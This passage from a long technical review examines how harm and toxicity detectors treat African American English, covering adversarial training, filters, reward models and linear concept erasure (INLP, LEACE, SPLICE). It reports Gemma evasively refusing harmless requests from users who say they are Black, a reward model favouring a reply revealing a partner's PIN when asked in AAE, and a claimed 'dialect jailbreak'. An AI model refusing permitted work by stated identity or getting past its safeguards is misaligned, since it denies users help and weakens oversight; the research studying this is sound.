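| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 21% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 83% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% | 85% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 86% |

The last five models are within 5 points of one another in accuracy, but gpt-4.1-mini misses more than three times as much harm as Gemma-2-9B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers. It is 28 points more accurate than the original but misses nearly three times as much harm, so detection can get worse while accuracy improves.

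The four guard models had lower false alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses reflect a narrower definition of harm rather than a failure to recognise harm.

Hu also calculates which model would cost a website least, using the formula

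(1 − π) × false positive rate + πλ × miss rate

where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many false alarms a miss is worth. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the six open models in the main comparison, at 0.12, even though it misses 54% of the harm. Flagging nothing would cost only 0.05. If a miss is worth ten false alarms, Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest at 0.22, and flagging nothing costs 0.50. Whether a drop in accuracy is acceptable therefore depends on λ, which data can't determine.

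Most of these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's leading ones. Hu reports no results by group or dialect, so Safety-Flag can't show whom the errors affect. Swapping the letters of the two answer options reversed the main type of error in 4 of 12 checks, so even a before-and-after comparison needs identical instructions.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers have often used Perspective's scores as ground truth when comparing platforms or models. A detector judged against those scores is marked wrong whenever it catches veiled hate that Perspective misses. Once Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements on new text. Jigsaw offers no direct migration support, and the replacement models make different errors from Perspective and from one another. Fixed sets of human-labelled texts will be the safer basis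 for comparisons over time.

A convincing study would train the same detector with and without the confound and set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate on carefully checked harmless texts. Annotators who know the dialect or the group would then relabel the disputed items, and the researchers would report miss rates for each targeted group. If the detector trained without the confound still missed more harmful texts under the new labels, removing the confound would have weakened detection. If the difference disappeared, it would have come from errors in the original labels.

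The published studies of removal use only parts of this design. Khani and Liang reported errors for each identity term, but measured them against the original labels. Zhou and colleagues relabelled AAE tweets, but reported no miss rate for them. One obstacle is the amount of data required. Based on Dixon and colleagues' word counts, a random sample would need about 67,000 Wikipedia comments to include 200 toxic ones containing "gay". Researchers can search for such comments instead, but the search terms may introduce a new confound.

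## Whether dialect can be separated from toxicity

A dialect is harder to remove from a comment than a group's name, partly because much of the dialect is grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* sorts the grammatical markers of AAE into four classes: auxiliary forms such as "finna" (about to); the habitual "be" in "he be working"; words before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished"; and sentence-level constructions such as "ain't nobody". When the researchers tested whether six language models would continue tweets in AAE or in standard English, every class of marker was associated with a preference for standard English in every model. The preference was strongest for sentence-level constructions. A detector that has learned to react to AAE could be reacting to any of these markers, so blocking a few of them leaves the rest.

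Vocabulary causes a different problem, because some words that AAE speakers use with affection are slurs elsewhere. Sabadin and colleagues point to two HateCheck texts containing the same racial slur. In one, the writer tells someone they are nothing more than that word. In the other, written in AAE, the writer uses it for friends who are like family. If developers hide the word from the detector, it loses much of its evidence of the attack, but if they leave the word in, the detector may flag the affectionate text. The four detectors in the original HateCheck tests correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless texts with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contain much harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

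### Training against an adversary

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to train a detector to remove dialect information from its representation of a tweet. A recurrent encoder *H* turns a tweet *x* into a vector. A classifier *C* uses the vector to predict the harm label *y*, and an adversary *D* uses it to predict *z*, whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE).

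Training has two phases. The encoder and classifier first train together, as in an ordinary detector, to minimise

Σ *L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*)

where *L* is the loss. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps to predict the label, including dialect. The second phase alternates between two steps. The adversary trains alone to minimise *L*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *z*), so that it learns to read the dialect from the current vectors. Then the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier minimise the average of

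α *L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*) + (1 − α) *L*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives AAE a probability of exactly 0.5, so the encoder learns to produce vectors from which the adversary cannot predict whether a text is in AAE.

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives hiding the dialect 19 times the weight of predicting the label. Suppose that *L* is cross-entropy and that the adversary assigns a 90% probability to a tweet being in AAE. If the encoder changes the vector so that this probability drops to 50%, the weighted second term falls by 0.49. If the same change lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label from 95% to 50%, the weighted first term rises by only 0.03. The encoder can therefore lower the objective while losing much of the information about harm. But larger values of α led to overfitting, and values near zero badly damaged classification.

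They used the two tweet collections in which Sap and colleagues had found annotators' bias against AAE. Neither collection records dialect, so they estimated it with a statistical model and counted a tweet as AAE if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it was. They also ran the detectors on 20,000 tweets by users associated with AAE and assumed they were all harmless, since hate speech is rare. The table compares an ordinary detector with the adversarially trained one.

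| | Larger collection, ordinary | Larger collection, adversary | Smaller collection, ordinary | Smaller collection, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tweets | 81.2% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Harmless AAE flagged as offensive | 20.9% | 17.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Harmless AAE flagged as hate | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| The 20,000 AAE tweets, flagged as offensive | 16.4% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 24.3% |

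On the larger collection, the adversary modestly reduced false positives and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the smaller one, false positives rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because annotators had marked 97% of the AAE test tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. The rise amounts to about two tweets. But the small sample can't explain why false positives also didn't fall on the 20,000 other tweets. If the training data had the same skew, the encoder may have seen too few harmless AAE tweets to learn what they look like.

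Even the success on the larger collection is little evidence of how well the detectors catch toxic tweets, because the study reports no miss rate for AAE. Annotators had labelled 71% of the AAE test tweets toxic, so a rise of only 1.3 percentage points in the miss rate would add as many errors as the drop in false positives removed. Xia and colleagues also chose the version of each detector with the lowest false positive rate on validation data, which favours versions that flag fewer tweets overall, including toxic ones.

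### Why accuracy collapsed

As training continued, the adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by 2 to 10 points. The detector's accuracy on toxicity then dropped sharply after 6 passes through the smaller collection, or 8 through the larger. Xia and colleagues conclude that they could not completely remove dialect from the representation without making the detector less accurate.

The collapse shows that this encoder used overlapping features for dialect and toxicity. It doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the language or from the labels. If annotators' mistakes are the cause, some loss of measured accuracy is unavoidable. In the smaller collection, annotators labelled AAE tweets toxic about 21 percentage points more often than other tweets. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, if a detector flags both sets equally often, its error rates on the two sets, measured against those labels,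 must add up to at least that gap. Better labels, which Zhou and colleagues tried to obtain by translating tweets, would lower this minimum.

The training method may also be part of the problem. The adversary had lost only a few points of accuracy when the detector collapsed, so the encoder was apparently destroying information about toxicity while keeping much of the information about dialect. Using several adversaries hid the dialect better but did not reliably reduce false positives. More precise methods, including nonlinear erasure, might do less damage.

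In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020, reposted in 2025), Iftimie and Zinn tested adversarial training on a stronger encoder. They used the larger collection and added a simpler method that trains the classifier and adversary at the same time. The adversary's error signal is multiplied by a negative number before it reaches the encoder, so updates that would have improved the adversary's predictions worsen them instead.

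They first trained on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets but kept each dialect's original mix of labels, so AAE tweets were still more often labeled abusive. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 83% to below 35% in most runs, yet the gap in false positives between dialects hardly changed. Even accuracy that low doesn't prove the dialect information is gone, because an adversary that always gives the same answer, or the wrong one, can score below chance while the vectors still encode dialect.

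Both methods narrowed the gap more after Iftimie and Zinn gave the two dialects the same mix of labels, but mainly because the detectors flagged more harmless white-aligned tweets. The detectors also missed fewer abusive tweets in white-aligned English and, to some extent, in AAE. They treated the two dialects more alike, but were not much fairer to people who write harmless tweets in AAE. The improvement disappeared when the researchers merged the four labels into two.

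In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) reweighted the training examples, without changing the representation, to weaken the influence of phrases that correlate strongly with a label. Before reweighting, their BERT detectors assigned labels such as "hate" more often to AAE tweets. Reweighting reduced the difference considerably. But the test, like the audits by Davidson and colleagues, compared how often detectors flagged two sets of tweets that nobody had judged for harmfulness, so it can't show whether detection got worse.

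### Language models steered away from toxicity

Developers have also used toxicity labels to stop language models from writing abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of doing this to GPT-2, an early language model. One trains the model further on non-toxic text. Another uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors as it writes. A third combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier scores as least toxic.

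They measured the damage with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text's words well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. With the method that adjusts internal vectors, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. For AAE, they compared tweets with white-aligned versions of the same content. Perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions without detoxification. It was almost 400 times as high when they applied the method at its strongest setting to the smaller model.

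Human judgements were consistent with this. Crowdworkers compared continuations by the original and detoxified models for 50 AAE prompts and 50 white-aligned ones. Every detoxified model was more likely to go off topic after an AAE prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between AAE and toxic labels in the training data, which is plausible, although they did not test it by training on corrected labels. Their results show models handling harmless AAE badly, but they did not measure whether the models still recognised harm in AAE.

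### Filters and reward models

Current language models can pick up a bias against AAE before anyone trains them to refuse, because developers filter the training text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 public collections of training text. AAE made up as little as 0.007% of the documents in a general-purpose collection. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English.

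One collection exists with and without a filter that deletes pages containing words on a block list. The filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as AAE. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers to judge samples from both versions. The filter had removed many texts that these annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyping, but they still judged 29% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate for a language model to generate. The block list therefore removes too much AAE while leaving a good deal of objectionable text in the collection.

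These figures depend on the dialect classifier, which comes from the same research as the one that Xia and colleagues used. It was often wrong on web pages. Annotators found features of AAE in 45% of the texts it rated between 0.5 and 0.6 for probability of AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. Some of the rejected text that was counted as AAE was therefore probably not AAE. On text from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversations than tweets or song lyrics, which suggests that they responded to vocabulary more than to grammar. The classifier was built for tweets, so it is probably more reliable there, but adversarial training on its output still suppresses whatever it associates with AAE, which may include words that matter for detecting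 abuse.

After this first stage of training, developers often use a reward model to score possible replies, and the language model learns from those scores which requests to refuse. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE. On average, the models scored the better reply higher 4 percentage points less often in AAE than in the original versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

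The models erred toward both harmful replies and needless refusals. One model preferred a refusal when asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred a reply that gave the number when asked in AAE. Another preferred a refusal to a sympathetic answer about where to have a sick dog put down when the replies were in AAE. The average of 4 points combines such cases with ordinary mistakes about helpfulness, so it doesn't measure how much harm the models would let through.

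The translations may also exaggerate the bias. All 17 models scored the standard English replies higher than the translated ones. On texts that people wrote in AAE and others rewrote in standard English, six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. Reward models normally score replies to prompts, but these texts had no prompts, so neither test is conclusive.

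### Stated identity and dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their race with how they respond when users only write in a dialect. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia, such as one about criticism of anarchism. Some requests began with a short description of the user, such as a Black man who works in sales. Others had no description but gave the instruction in AAE or Singaporean English.

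Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete 1,743 requests but openly refused only 38 of them. It answered the rest evasively, for example by asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count these evasions as soft refusals.

| Request to Gemma | Soft refusals out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 |
| Instruction in standard English, no description | 95 |
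| Instruction in Singaporean English | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the difference between 630 and 116 a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that AAE gets a request past the model's safeguards. But Gemma evaded slightly fewer standard English requests without a description than AAE requests, which doesn't support that reading for AAE. The model apparently reacted to the stated identity, much as early toxicity classifiers reacted to the word "gay". The sentences were also mostly harmless, and Haq and Saldías leave open whether a dialect would help malicious requests get through.

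*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tries to reduce dialect bias by steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs. The researchers took 7,000 AAE tweets and their translations into standard English, subtracted the vector for each translation from the vector for the original, and averaged the differences. The average gives a direction **v** at each layer that points from standard English towards AAE. They then replaced each vector **h** in four layers with

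**h** + β*w***v**

where β sets the overall strength and *w* the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, they added noise to the AAE words in a text, restored the original vector at one layer at a time, and looked for the layers that did most to bring back a preference for AAE.

After an AAE context, steered models chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Their choices after standard English changed by at most 3 points, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5. The models also became more likely to assign the same sentiment to a tweet and its translation. For Phi-4, agreement rose from 74% to 86%. Developers can apparently change how a model treats dialect without damaging much else, which is more encouraging than the collapse under adversarial training.

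But agreement does not establish accuracy, and the study did not test how steering affects harm detection. The tweets include slurs and profanity, and if the translations soften this language, the direction will encode harshness as well as dialect. Steering along it could then change how abusive the model rates a tweet.

### Missed harm in AAE

Iftimie and Zinn measured missed abuse in AAE only against annotators' labels. *Not Safe for All* offers better evidence because its labels don't depend on dialect. The researchers translated 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts into AAE and four other dialects, and gave every translation the label of the original. The table shows how three text filters performed.

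| | Missed, standard English | Missed, AAE | False positives, standard English | False positives, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 28.4% | 11.9% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| LatentGuard | 62.7% | 47.6% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.0% | 73.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

NSFW-T, an open classifier, caught about 16 points more of the harmful prompts when they were in AAE and flagged about 17 points more of the harmless ones. AAE seems to raise its scores for both kinds of prompt without making it worse at telling them apart, so a higher threshold for AAE might correct much of the problem. But removing the dialect would also remove this increase, so the filter could miss more harm in AAE than it does now. OpenAI Moderation already misses more harm in AAE. To test whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, the researchers added typos that changed the prompts about as much as AAE did.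 The typos accounted for 1.2 points of the 3.1-point drop in detection.

They also retrained a classifier of the same kind as NSFW-T. When the training data contained only standard English, its false positive rates for the dialects and for standard English differed by 11.5 points on average. When just 1% of the data was in dialect, the difference fell below 0.2 points, and detection of harmful prompts remained almost equal across dialects. A detector can evidently learn to ignore dialect without missing more harm when the labels don't depend on dialect.

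However, this task was easy because the harmful prompts came from a collection of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions. The retrained classifiers were often more than 99% accurate. Also, a language model wrote the dialect versions, so they can't show whether a detector would still separate abuse from affection when both contain the same slur.

A more demanding study would use texts written by AAE speakers, including pairs like the two HateCheck texts, and have other speakers label them after seeing the conversation. The researchers would then compare miss rates with and without the dialect at the same false positive rate. They would need many harmful examples. With 500 harmful AAE texts and a miss rate around 30%, the 95% margin of error for each rate is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the drop in detection for OpenAI Moderation. With 2,000 texts, it is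 about 2 points.

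## What linear erasure takes out along with the confound

When Xia and colleagues trained a detector against an adversary, the detector lost much of its ability to recognise toxicity, while its representation still encoded much of the dialect. Linear erasure is more controlled because it leaves the encoder unchanged and applies one fixed linear transformation to the finished representation, so developers can calculate exactly what it removes. If harm and the confound are correlated, erasure also removes some of the harm signal, mostly from harmful items that carry the confound.

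Erasure targets linear classifiers because the last layer of a neural detector, which makes the final decision, is usually linear, and so are the simplest probes. A representation linearly guards a confound if no linear classifier can learn to predict the confound from it.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Developers first train a linear classifier to predict the confound from the representation **x**. The classifier computes a weighted sum **w**·**x**, so its output depends only on the component of **x** along the direction **w**. With **w** scaled to length 1, they remove that component:

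**x**′ = **x** − (**w**·**x**)**w**

Since **w**·**x**′ is always zero, the classifier now gives the same output for every input. A new classifier can often still predict the confound from other directions, so developers train one on the projected representations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear classifier predicts the confound better than always guessing its more common value. If the confound has two values, each round removes one dimension.

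Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender associations from word vectors in 35 rounds. Before the removal, a linear classifier could distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones with perfect accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the method only prevents linear classifiers from detecting the associations.

Many rounds of INLP can remove a large part of the representation. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds to remove 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT. This deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds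 of INLP and changed the other relationships between words less. That projection removes the direction that connects the average vector without the concept to the average vector with it.

### Erasure in a single step

Belrose and colleagues proved that equal averages are enough to prevent linear prediction of the confound. A linear predictor's average output over a set of items equals its output for the set's average representation. So if items with and without the confound have the same average representation, every linear predictor gives both sets the same average output. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, varying the outputs around that average can't reduce the expected loss, so the best linear predictor gives every item the same output. Conversely, if the best linear predictor gives every item the same output, the averages must be equal. For a yes-or-no confound, the averages are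 equal exactly when the confound has zero covariance with every number in the representation.

Many linear transformations meet this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance:

**x**′ = **x** − **M**⁻¹**PM**(**x** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average representation. Multiplying by **M** whitens the data, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. **P** keeps only the part along the whitened covariances with the confound, **M**⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from **x**. A projection without whitening can also meet the condition, but it usually changes the representation more. LEACE removes one dimension for a yes-or-no confound. For the 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

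Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender, the confound, from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in the share whose profession was correctly identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084. In a similar test by Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP with 300 classifiers narrowed the gap about as much, from 0.184 to 0.095, but lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

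Even a minimal eraser harms a model that needs the erased feature. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions had no effect. An older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations within the representation raised the loss to 3.24, so at least roughly half of its damage was avoidable.

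The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it covers only linear predictors and convex losses.

### A case small enough to calculate

Let *W* be 1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones, and let *Z* be 1 for items with the confound and −1 for the others. Half of the items are harmful, half have the confound, and the correlation between *W* and *Z* is *r*. At *r* = 0.8, *W* and *Z* agree for 90% of items. The representation is the pair (*W*, *Z*), so a detector could read harm from the first coordinate and ignore the second.

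It might seem enough to delete the second coordinate. But that leaves (*W*, 0), and a linear classifier could still predict *Z* from *W* with 90% accuracy. To meet its condition, LEACE has to change the harm coordinate too. The covariances with *Z* are *r* for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and the formula reduces to

(*W*, *Z*) − *Z*(*r*, 1) = (*W* − *rZ*, 0)

The covariance between *W* − *rZ* and *Z* is *r* − *r* = 0, as the condition requires. At *r* = 0.8, harmful items with the confound now score 0.2 and harmless items without it score −0.2, so the gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.4. Harmful items without the confound score 1.8, and harmless items with it score −1.8.

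A threshold at zero would still classify every item correctly if the detector could read the score exactly. The table shows the miss rates when its readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| *r* | Harmful, with the confound | Harmful, without it | All harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.8 | 34.5% | 0.02% | 31.0% |
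| 0.95 | 46.0% | under 0.01% | 44.9% |

Without erasure, a detector that reads only the first coordinate misses 2.3% of the harm, whatever *r* is. False alarms mirror the misses. After erasure at *r* = 0.8, the detector flags 0.02% of the harmless items with the confound, the items that removal is meant to protect, but 34.5% of the harmless items without it. Flagging everything with the confound would miss only 10% of the harm in this case, a third of what the detector misses after erasure.

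The example is heavily simplified. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and harm and the confound don't each have their own coordinate. Real data are rarely half harmful, and developers can move the threshold. Where the noise is added matters less, because adding the same noise to the harm coordinate before the projection would give the same miss rates. The biggest simplification is probably that only one number remains after the projection. A real representation may also encode harm in ways that the eraser doesn't affect, and a nonlinear detector could use them.

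The example also shows how narrow the guarantee is. Without noise, *W* − *rZ* has the same sign as *W*, so at *r* = 0.8 the sign still predicts the confound correctly for 90% of items. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy won't find this rule, because a constant output has a lower loss.

### The same loss in real representations

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this loss. Let β be the difference in harm rates between items with and without the confound. After erasure, the separation between harmful items with the confound and harmless items without it is 1 − β times what it was before. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and a detector that separates harm equally well with and without the confound. In the two-coordinate case, β equals *r*, which gives the same drop from 2 to 0.4.

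In the example of the 10,000 comments, β is 40% minus 5%, or 0.35. Suppose a detector ranks an abusive comment above a harmless one 90% of the time, whether or not either one mentions the group. After erasure, it would do so about 80% of the time when only the abusive comment mentions the group, and about 96% of the time when only the harmless one does.

He et al. tested LEACE on detectors of collapsed lungs, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The confound was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the AUROC of linear and nonlinear detectors before and after erasure. The last two rows show how well the linear detector distinguished each kind of collapsed lung from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

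| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear detector, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Linear detector, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Linear, collapsed lung with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 |
| Linear, collapsed lung without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 |

The linear detector had apparently been using the tube as a shortcut, since treated cases were easier for it to detect than untreated ones. After erasure, treated cases became much harder to detect, as the calculation predicts for items that carry the confound. Losing the shortcut alone should have made the two about equally hard. The nonlinear detector's performance fell only a little, so most of the information was still in the representation, in a form that a linear detector couldn't use.

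The damage is much smaller when the correlation is weak. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, the average β was 0.23, and comparisons between items with and without the confound lowered the linear detectors' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04. Over all 85 pairs, the drop was just over 0.01.

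### Why a probe for the confound also learns harm

INLP has a further problem because it has to train classifiers for the confound. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass. A classifier trained to recognise grass can use the cow's horns as evidence, and because INLP removes whatever the classifier uses, it removes information about the horns too.

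Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier can use the horns even when the grass alone is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because training tends to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest items.

Suppose each representation is a pair (*h*, *c*), where *h* is 1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones, and *c* is evidence of a confound with label *Z*, which is 1 or −1. For half of the items, *h* = *Z* and *c* = *Z*. For the other half, *h* = −*Z* and *c* = 3*Z*. Harm and the confound are therefore uncorrelated, and the sign of *c* always matches *Z*. A classifier that predicts *Z* from *c* alone has a margin of 1, set by the first half of the items. One that weights *h* and *c* equally has a margin of 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin produces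 the second classifier.

INLP then removes the direction in which *h* and *c* rise together. This moves every item in the first half to (0, 0), so no detector can tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The other items still reveal the confound, so a second round deletes what is left. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first round can mix or damage the features in a way that later rounds can't undo, and that enough rounds can destroy the whole representation.

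Their experiments used three real tasks and a synthetic one. They trained each classifier only on items with the same value of the confound, so it could not learn to use the confound. A good eraser should therefore leave its accuracy unchanged. They then applied about 20 rounds of INLP. The data used to fit INLP varied in how often the label and the confound agreed, from 50% of items (no correlation) to nearly all.

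One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the confound. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between label and confound except zero. On two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation. One of these was predicting a tweet's sentiment, with African American English or standard English as the confound. These figures are for classifiers that stayed fixed during erasure, which exaggerates the practical damage. Retraining the last layer after each round helped, but when the label and confound agreed for over 80% of items, accuracy still dropped by more than 20% on the three tasks reported.

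Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In Kumar and colleagues' synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the confound was text length, which agreed with the label in 80% of examples. The classifier ignored length before the erasure, but when its accuracy first dropped, changing only the length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

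Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they introduced INLP. They trained a network to predict whether tweets were happy or sad, varying the share of happy tweets that were written in AAE and using the reverse proportions for sad tweets. The gap in the table is the difference between AAE and standard English in the share of tweets whose sentiment the network classified correctly.

| Happy tweets in AAE | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
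|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. At 80%, dialect was a useful clue to sentiment, and a network without that clue might be expected to score about 76%, its accuracy when there was no correlation. But accuracy fell to 67%, so INLP probably removed evidence of sentiment as well, even though each round's classifier was trained only on tweets with the same sentiment, which made sentiment less useful as a clue to dialect. The network had been trained on correlated data, which may have mixed the two features before the erasure began.

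The number of rounds also mattered. At 80%, the first 180 rounds narrowed the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy, while later rounds reduced accuracy more. Developers can choose how many rounds to run, but if they stop early, a linear classifier may still be able to predict the dialect.

### What balanced data can fix

Defenders of erasure can reply that these losses reflect the correlation in the data used to fit the eraser, and that balanced data would reduce them. The two-coordinate case supports this, since at *r* = 0 LEACE turns (*W*, *Z*) into (*W*, 0) and the detector misses 2.3% of harmful items, the same share as without erasure. In general, LEACE doesn't change any linear score that has zero covariance with the confound. In the example with *h* and *c*, where INLP destroyed the harm signal, LEACE gives (*h*, −*h*) and preserves the signal completely.

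The reply is weaker for INLP. Without a correlation, INLP lowered accuracy by only one point in the test on dialect and sentiment, and accuracy did not collapse on the three real tasks that Kumar and colleagues studied. But on their synthetic task, accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation, although the features for number words and for length could each have given perfect accuracy. Even with balanced labels, INLP's classifiers can use evidence of harm to widen their margin.

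Developers can fit an eraser to balanced data even if the comments on their website are unbalanced. From the 10,000 comments, they could take 400 abusive and 600 harmless ones that mention the group, and the same numbers that don't mention it. In the two-coordinate case, an eraser fitted to balanced data gives (*W*, 0) on the website too, so the miss rate stays at 2.3%. However, the guarantee no longer holds there, because harm still predicts the confound. That would matter if the aim were to hide the confound from anyone who sees the representation, but it seems acceptable for a harm detector, since what remains is evidence of harm.

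Balancing by discarding comments also makes the eraser less precise. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference in averages that LEACE leaves on new data is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 2,000 comments instead of 10,000, it would be about five times as large. The problem is worst when the correlation is strongest, because one of the four combinations is then rare, as harmless AAE tweets are in the smaller of the two tweet collections.

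Balancing also depends on accurate harm labels. Suppose developers balance the data so that half of the comments in each set are labeled "abusive", but a quarter of those labels are wrong for comments that mention the group, as in the earlier example. Only 37.5% of these comments are then really abusive, compared with 50% of the others. If the representation encodes real harm, it will correlate negatively with mentions of the group, and LEACE will turn *W* into *W* + 0.125*Z*. This raises the score of harmless comments that mention the group from −1 to −0.875 and their false positive rate from 2.3% to 4.0%, even though the eraser was meant to protect them.

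Developers who can't balance the data could instead give the eraser the harm labels and have it directly preserve the information needed to detect harm, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

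## Whether an eraser can spare the evidence of harm

The method that Holstege and colleagues propose is called SPLICE, or SPLINCE in later papers. Like LEACE, it multiplies the representation **x** by a matrix **P** that removes its covariance with the confound *Z*. It also requires **P** to leave the covariance with the harm label *W* unchanged:

**P** Cov(**x**, *Z*) = **0** and **P** Cov(**x**, *W*) = Cov(**x**, *W*)

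SPLICE uses the matrix that changes the representation least while meeting both constraints. LEACE meets only the first, so it can lose most of what the second protects. In a set of biographies where being a professor and being male went together 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance between the representation and the profession, whereas SPLICE keeps all of it by construction.

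### What SPLICE keeps

The two-coordinate case shows how little this can help. The representation there is (*W*, *Z*), and LEACE leaves *W* − *rZ*, where *r* is the correlation between harm and the confound. SPLICE leaves

(*W* − *rZ*) / (1 − *r*²) × (1, *r*)

which is the same number on a larger scale. At *r* = 0.8, harmful items with the confound score 0.56 on the first coordinate instead of 0.2, but harmless items without it score −0.56 instead of −0.2. Any noise in the representation grows by the same factor. A detector trained on the result still misses 34.5% of the harmful items that carry the confound, as it did after LEACE.

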